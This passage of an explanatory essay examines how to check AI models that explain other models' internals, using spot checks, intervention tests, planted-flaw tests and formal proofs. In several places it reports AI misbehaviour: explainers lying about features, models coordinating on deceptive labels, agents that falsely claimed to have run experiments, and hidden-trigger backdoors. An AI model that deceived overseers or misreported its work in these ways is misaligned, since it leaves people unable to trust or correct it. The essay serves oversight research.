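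However, representation engineering does not need an explainer model. A method that relies on one is probably vulnerable to at least two more of the conditions. It could fail if summaries are not much easier to check than to write, or if the target model suddenly becomes much more capable than the explainer. Dung and Mai list both as weaknesses of training on AI feedback.

### Choosing a different explainer

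The fifth premise, that evidence about the explainer's behaviour is as weak as evidence about the target's, may not hold if the explainer is a different model, because people may have much better reasons to trust it. An older model may have worked for millions of users over several years, and researchers may have studied it in many experiments. A weaker model is probably also worse at recognising tests, so its test results may be a better guide to how it normally behaves.

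A weaker explainer is also more likely to make mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that cheap AI judges will be less accurate than careful oversight and will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee. Whether a weaker explainer is still worth using depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of other checks. Suppose a behavioural test misses 10% of dangerous cases. A strong explainer also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the test's. A weaker explainer misses 20%, but the correlation is only 0.2. By the formula above, the test and the strong explainer together miss 4.6% of dangerous cases, while the test and the weaker one miss 4.4%. With these invented numbers, the weaker explainer is slightly more useful, even though it misses twice as many cases on its own.

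Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing an explainer from a different company. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different ones, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A company should therefore measure how a particular pair of models performs together rather than rely on who developed them.

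The choice may matter more as models improve. To measure how similar two models' mistakes are, Goel and colleagues started from this formula:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question here if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they should agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5. The researchers' own measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. They found that mistakes had become more similar as models became more capable. If that trend continues, an explainer that is both capable and independent will be harder to find.

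Some tools limit which model can do the explaining. An NLA's two models, for example, start as copies of the target model, so they may begin with all of its blind spots. Researchers can still use a different model to choose which activations to translate and to judge the resulting text.

If people don't trust an explainer's behaviour, they could also look inside it, but unless it is small enough for them to read, they will need another explainer to do so. This chain of explainers can end with a model that people have good independent reasons to trust, or with a claim they can check themselves. Each step helps only if it adds new evidence.

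Using AI to check AI could also become circular. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not capable of secretly working against their developers. The review raises the possibility that AI systems will help build the monitors, tests and record-keeping later used to oversee AI systems, in which case the oversight would no longer be an independent safeguard. An interpretability team would face the same problem if AI models wrote its tools, ran them and summarised the results.

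### What survives of the argument

AI summaries can still be useful despite this argument, because people can confirm many of the reported problems without trusting the explainer, and can often choose an explainer they know more about than the target. But the argument still applies when a summary says that a model is free of some danger and nobody else has read the material behind it. People can then be only as confident in that claim as they are that the explainer would have found and reported the danger.

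How much such a summary should reassure them depends heavily on whether the AI reader tends to miss the same behaviours as other checks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. A behavioural test and an AI reader would each miss it one time in 10, and neither raises false alarms. A clean test result lowers the chance to about 1.1%. The table shows the effect of adding a clean summary from the AI reader.

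| The two checks' misses | Remaining chance of a hidden danger |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.11% |
| Half have a common cause | 0.58% |
| All have a common cause | 1.1% |

The summary could make the danger ten times less likely, or it could make no difference. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need many models with known hidden problems that resemble those that might arise on their own.

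Olah's middle way can help, because a person may make different mistakes from an AI model. Suppose an explainer misses one dangerous case in 10. A second copy that makes the same mistakes would catch none of the missed cases. A person who misses three in 10, independently of the explainer, would reduce the share of dangerous cases that go unnoticed to 3%. So a person can be less accurate than the explainer and still be a more useful second check than a copy of it. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that people are fast becoming the weak link in oversight, as AI systems produce longer and more complex outputs. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case adds that people tend to check AI systems less carefully as they come to trust them.

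The middle way also requires someone to decide which parts are important. If the explainer decides, people will only check the findings it reports. They can avoid this by choosing some of the parts themselves or at random, but they also need to be able to judge the parts they choose. The participants who tried to identify which sentences an AI model's reasoning depended on did barely better than guessing. A reader with that accuracy would add almost nothing to an AI summary, even if the reader and the AI made independent mistakes.

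## Ways to check an AI reader

An explainer model can mislead people by making mistakes, being dishonest, or missing the same problems that their other checks miss. People can catch some of these failures without reading everything the explainer read, and the simplest way is to check a sample of its work.

### Spot checks

Suppose 1% of the labels in a dictionary are false. A person picks labels at random and compares each one with the texts that activate the feature. The chance that n checks include at least one false label is

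1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a person checks 300 of an AI reader's labels, chosen at random, and finds them all correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its labels are false. At a minute per label, this takes five hours, even for a dictionary of 30 million features, because the size of the dictionary makes almost no difference to the number of checks needed. But 1% of 30 million is 300,000, so a great many labels could still be false.

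Random spot checks work well for measuring ordinary mistakes, and they can stop a dishonest explainer from lying often if it can't predict which labels people will check. But they are very unlikely to find a single false label, which may be enough to hide one dangerous feature. If one label is false in a dictionary of 30 million, checking 10,000 labels would take a month of full-time work and have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, people would have to check 95% of the dictionary.

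These figures hold only if the person always recognises a false label. Someone who notices only half of them needs about 600 checks instead of 300. If people have no concept for what a feature responds to, more checks may not help. Checking labels also cannot reveal a feature that the dictionary left out.

People are more likely to find a false label if they choose which features to check according to their influence on an output. Suppose a model has deleted a file without permission, and one falsely labelled feature accounts for 1% of the features' total influence on that decision. If each feature's chance of selection is proportional to its influence, 300 picks have a 95% chance of including the falsely labelled feature, even though it is one of 30 million.

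Choosing features by their influence on an output is most useful when people already know which output they want to explain. A feature that detects a hidden trigger may have no influence until the trigger appears, so a search based on ordinary prompts would never select it. The influence scores also come from a replacement model and only roughly match the effects in the target model. A team could choose some features by influence and others at random, so that every feature has at least some chance of being selected.

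### Extending human judgements with software

Some software is designed to extend a person's judgements to features that nobody has checked. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual tool built for this and tried on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three explainer models had already labelled every feature. For each feature, the tool shows the labels, the phrases they share, their scores and examples of text that activates the feature.

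The user first compares pairs of similar features and looks for any that divide one concept arbitrarily. They then decide whether the labels for each remaining feature fit its examples. If not, they record whether the labels missed a pattern in the wording, missed a pattern in the context, or described a feature with no clear pattern. A simple classifier learns from these decisions and applies them to the other features. The tool suggests checking typical features first, then ones the classifier is unsure about, then ones that different classifiers disagree about.

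Three interpretability researchers each used the tool for about two hours and made 138 to 168 judgements. To mark their work, one of the tool's developers spent about eight hours on the 233 features that at least one expert had put into a final category by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same features, and the developer read its reasons before choosing the final answers. For each category, the team then calculated

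F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of features placed in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's features that the person or program found. The table gives the average of each over the five categories, and a perfect score is 1.

| Who judged the features | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert and the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
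| Two experts and the classifier | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |

A single expert with the tool did barely better than the automatic scores, mostly because the classifier extended the expert's judgements poorly. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The group of three did better mainly because at least one of them had judged every feature in the test by hand. The tool had picked many of these features because they were difficult, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones. But the results give little reason to think a hundred careful judgements can replace thousands.

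The experts were better than the automatic scores at catching features with no clear pattern. The scores alone identified 10% of these features and passed 58% as well explained, while the experts and their classifiers identified 67 to 87%. They were worse than the scores at finding arbitrary splits between features, although one expert found a good example by reading two features side by side. One feature responded to words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while "state" had a feature of its own. Each label looked right on its own, so checking one feature at a time would not have exposed the problem.

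One of the three experts read the explainers' common phrases before looking at the examples, and later reversed three decisions. Kim and colleagues think the phrases had anchored that expert's judgement. The other two, who studied the examples first, didn't have this problem. Three people are too few to establish much, but it seems sensible for a spot checker to look at the evidence before the AI summary. Otherwise the checker may adopt the explainer's mistakes and lose the main advantage of being a different kind of reader.

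### Changing the model to test an explanation

People can also test an explanation by changing a feature in the target model and checking whether the predicted effect follows. The target model determines the result, so the test can expose a lie as well as a mistake, and it works even if every explainer shares the same false belief. How much people learn from the test depends on how specific the prediction is.

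Suppose an explainer labels a feature "Texas", and people think there is a 50% chance that the label is right. They switch the feature off and see whether the model still answers "Austin" to a question about the capital of Texas. If the label is right, the answer changes 90% of the time. If the label is wrong, the answer still changes 60% of the time, because the feature might represent place names in general or something about the question's grammar. A successful test then raises the chance that the label is right only to

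0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

A sharper test is to replace the feature with one for California and predict that the answer becomes "Sacramento". In an invented example where this works for 70% of correct labels and 2% of wrong ones, success raises the chance that the label is correct to 97%. Coarse tests let vague explanations through because a label such as "geography" fits almost any change in the answer.

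Coarse tests can pass explanations that contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a tiny system whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that A alone produces the output, another that B alone does, and a third that both do. All three pass a common test that sets every unit outside the explanation to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same.

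A researcher can test whether only A matters, only B matters, or either one is enough by setting each to 1 in turn while the input is 0. Setting A to 1 makes the system output 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters, since the output would then be 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. Coarse tests can also make a real part of the mechanism look irrelevant, since switching off A alone changes nothing while B still works. Large networks often have backups like this, and researchers usually don't know in advance which parts can replace each other.

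*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests a more demanding test, in which researchers use an explanation to predict a feature's activations and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. This tests every part of the explanation at once. Current labels are far from passing, as EleutherAI found when it tried to use them in place of a dictionary's calculations.

Someone also has to check that the AI ran the experiments it reports. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes AI agents that claimed to have tested a model by removing parts of it when their code showed they had not. People can guard against this by running the experiment themselves with an ordinary program that the agent did not write.

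Even a well-designed intervention can test only a claim that somebody has made, so it can't reveal what a summary left out.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often an AI reader misses problems by giving it models with planted flaws. In a test like this, the AI auditor that looked for a hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 usually failed.

Researchers need many test models to show that a reader is reliable. If a reader finds the planted flaw in ten models out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, because a reader with that rate would find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 99% of flaws, researchers would need about 300 models and no misses. They also have to include models without a planted flaw, because a reader that reports a flaw in every model would never miss one.

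Researchers can use the same models to test whether two checks miss the same flaws. If they run a behavioural test and an AI reader on every model, they can count the flaws that both miss and see how much the second check adds. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports early signs that measuring how strongly a model's features interact may help to flag models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

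Planted flaws may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones, so tests that use them could overstate an AI reader's accuracy. A dishonest reader could also report planted flaws accurately and lie about real ones, if it can tell them apart. Researchers can make that harder by presenting test models in the same form as models in real audits, without labeling them as tests.

The opposite kind of test uses a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the trained model and on many random versions of it, then calculating

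p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random versions)

If a trained model beats all 20 random versions, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

They tried this on the language model BERT, using probes that tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Much of the information was already in the numbers the model starts with for each token, and it was still there after passing through random layers. The probes had found real information, but someone could easily have credited the model's layers with working it out.

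In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues used random networks to test AI-written labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of those models. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. The labels for the randomised models often scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

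The labels for the random models may well have been accurate. A random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers depended less on single words, as one would expect if the trained models had learned more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not establish that the features reflect anything the model learned.

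A team could check whether an explainer invents plans and motives by giving it a network with random weights without saying so. But a language model with random weights writes gibberish, so an explainer that sees its output will probably recognise the test. To make the test harder to recognise, the team could randomise only some of the layers, or use a copy from partway through training. An explainer that passes may still overlook real problems, because one that always reports nothing would also pass.

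### Weaker and unrelated readers

A second model that reads the same material can reveal many mistakes with little human effort. Where the two models explain a feature differently, at least one is wrong or incomplete, so people can concentrate on those features. The second model can also expose a lie by the first, unless it is dishonest in the same way.

Agreement among explainers is weaker evidence. For one feature in *DECODE*, the explainers agreed on the phrase "careful examination of records", but an expert who went back to the examples found several that did not fit. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Lermen and others that language models can coordinate to write deceptive feature labels. Having a second model approve a label may therefore protect people less than they think.

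An older, weaker explainer could be easier to trust, but it is unclear how well it could interpret a much stronger model. In most published experiments, the explainer was at least as capable as the target. GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons, Llama 3.1 70B labelled features of Gemma 2 9B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited Claude Haiku 3.5. The closest thing to a test of weaker explainers is EleutherAI's experiment with labels for Gemma 2 9B, in which Llama 3.1 8B identified almost as many of the active features as Llama 3.1 70B.

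This suggests that a reader's size may not matter much for deciding whether a label fits a text. But Gemma 2 9B is hardly stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, and neither did well. Deciding whether a label fits is also easier than coming up with one. A weak explainer may be able to check much of a strong explainer's work but still fail to recognise a concept that only stronger models have learned.

### Proofs that use an explanation

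A mathematical proof could make it unnecessary to trust the explainer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 small models, each with one attention layer and no MLP, that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Such a model has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate it is by trying them all, which would be impossible for a language model.

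An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. The researchers found that these models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. This let them group similar inputs and check only the worst case in each group. They assumed any part of a model they didn't understand did as much harm as possible.

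| How the proof works | Proved accuracy | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Uses some of the explanation | 95% | 34 million |
| Uses more of the explanation | 70% | 2 million |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a program takes a model's weights and an explanation, and calculates a level of performance that the model is certain to reach. A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee but not a false one, so people could use an explanation from a model they don't trust, even if it contains mistakes, lies or blind spots. For proofs of the same kind, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The models are equally accurate in all three rows, and only the guarantee gets weaker.

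The difficulty is that small gaps in an explanation add up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to turn a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that covers several layers at once, into a proof without writing one by hand for each model. The largest possible error after each layer is

new error = K × previous error + error added at this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers. After 40 layers it is more than 100 billion. Real errors are usually far smaller because many of them cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this unless somebody understands why they cancel.

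The method gave useful guarantees for single MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that affect the same neuron together. Penalising these interactions during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed activations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* presents this as a step towards proofs for larger models.

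Other researchers have proved narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees in vision models, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about attention in GPT-2 from one input to others close to it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified small circuits that close quotation marks and brackets. For a model the size of GPT-2, he first had to remove a standard component and replace attention heads with short programs, so a proof about the rebuilt circuit does not automatically apply to the original model. The rebuilt quotation circuit needed only three connections, but for a version of the task with brackets, he could extract an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

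### Certificates for feature dictionaries

A feature dictionary can also match a model on one prompt and fail on a reworded version of that prompt. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the most active features for a request were about growing a pathogen, but after a small change of wording they were about workplace culture. An honest explainer could describe the second set of features correctly and still let the dangerous request through.

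To see how bad such failures can get, the researchers calculated limits on how much a dictionary could differ from one layer of the model over a whole range of rewordings. They worked mainly with GPT-2 and also verified dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial at every layer and tended to grow in later ones. Retraining one dictionary reduced the limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of a prompt's 20 most active features that a rewording would not push the feature out of the top 20.

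Some of this instability comes from the target model, whose most likely next token changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings. The method can't yet follow a set of rewordings through an entire language model, so Ladner and Althoff study one layer at a time.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, reached a larger model by proving something weaker. They replace a model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and use the result to calculate a limit on the original model's prediction error:

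model's error ≤ error with reconstruction + difference between the errors + D × share of texts with unfamiliar features

D is the largest possible difference in error on one text. Unfamiliar features are those that did not appear in an earlier sample of text. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, for a total of about 7.2 bits. Allowing for the limited number of test texts raises the total to 7.9 bits.

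The certificate's 7.9 bits is well below the 17 bits for random guessing, so the researchers count it as informative. But an error of 7.9 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 240 equally likely tokens, while the model's measured error of 5.3 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 39. They also obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B.

At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B, replacing the activations damaged the model's predictions so much that no amount of extra test data would produce an informative certificate. The researchers kept only the 64 strongest features for each token, which may not suit every autoencoder, so running the same dictionaries another way might do better. These certificates don't establish that any feature has the meaning in its label, because a dictionary could preserve a model's predictions perfectly even if every label was wrong.

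### What people still have to read

People can accept a proof without following every calculation if they have good reason to trust the program that checks it, as with the four colour theorem, but they still need to understand the statement being proved.

A guarantee that a model finds the largest of four random numbers at least 99.9% of the time can be true even if someone trained the model to give a wrong answer whenever the first two numbers are both 13. Only 4,096 of the 16.8 million possible inputs, or about 0.02%, start that way. A reader has to notice that the guarantee concerns average performance on random inputs and doesn't rule out a hidden trigger.

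For this task, people could ask for a stronger theorem that covers every input, because they know exactly what a correct answer is. Gross and colleagues say their method can apply to any aspect of performance that someone can specify formally. To prove that a language model never deceives people, someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for a computer to check. Other people would then have to read the definition and decide whether it covers the behaviour that worries them.
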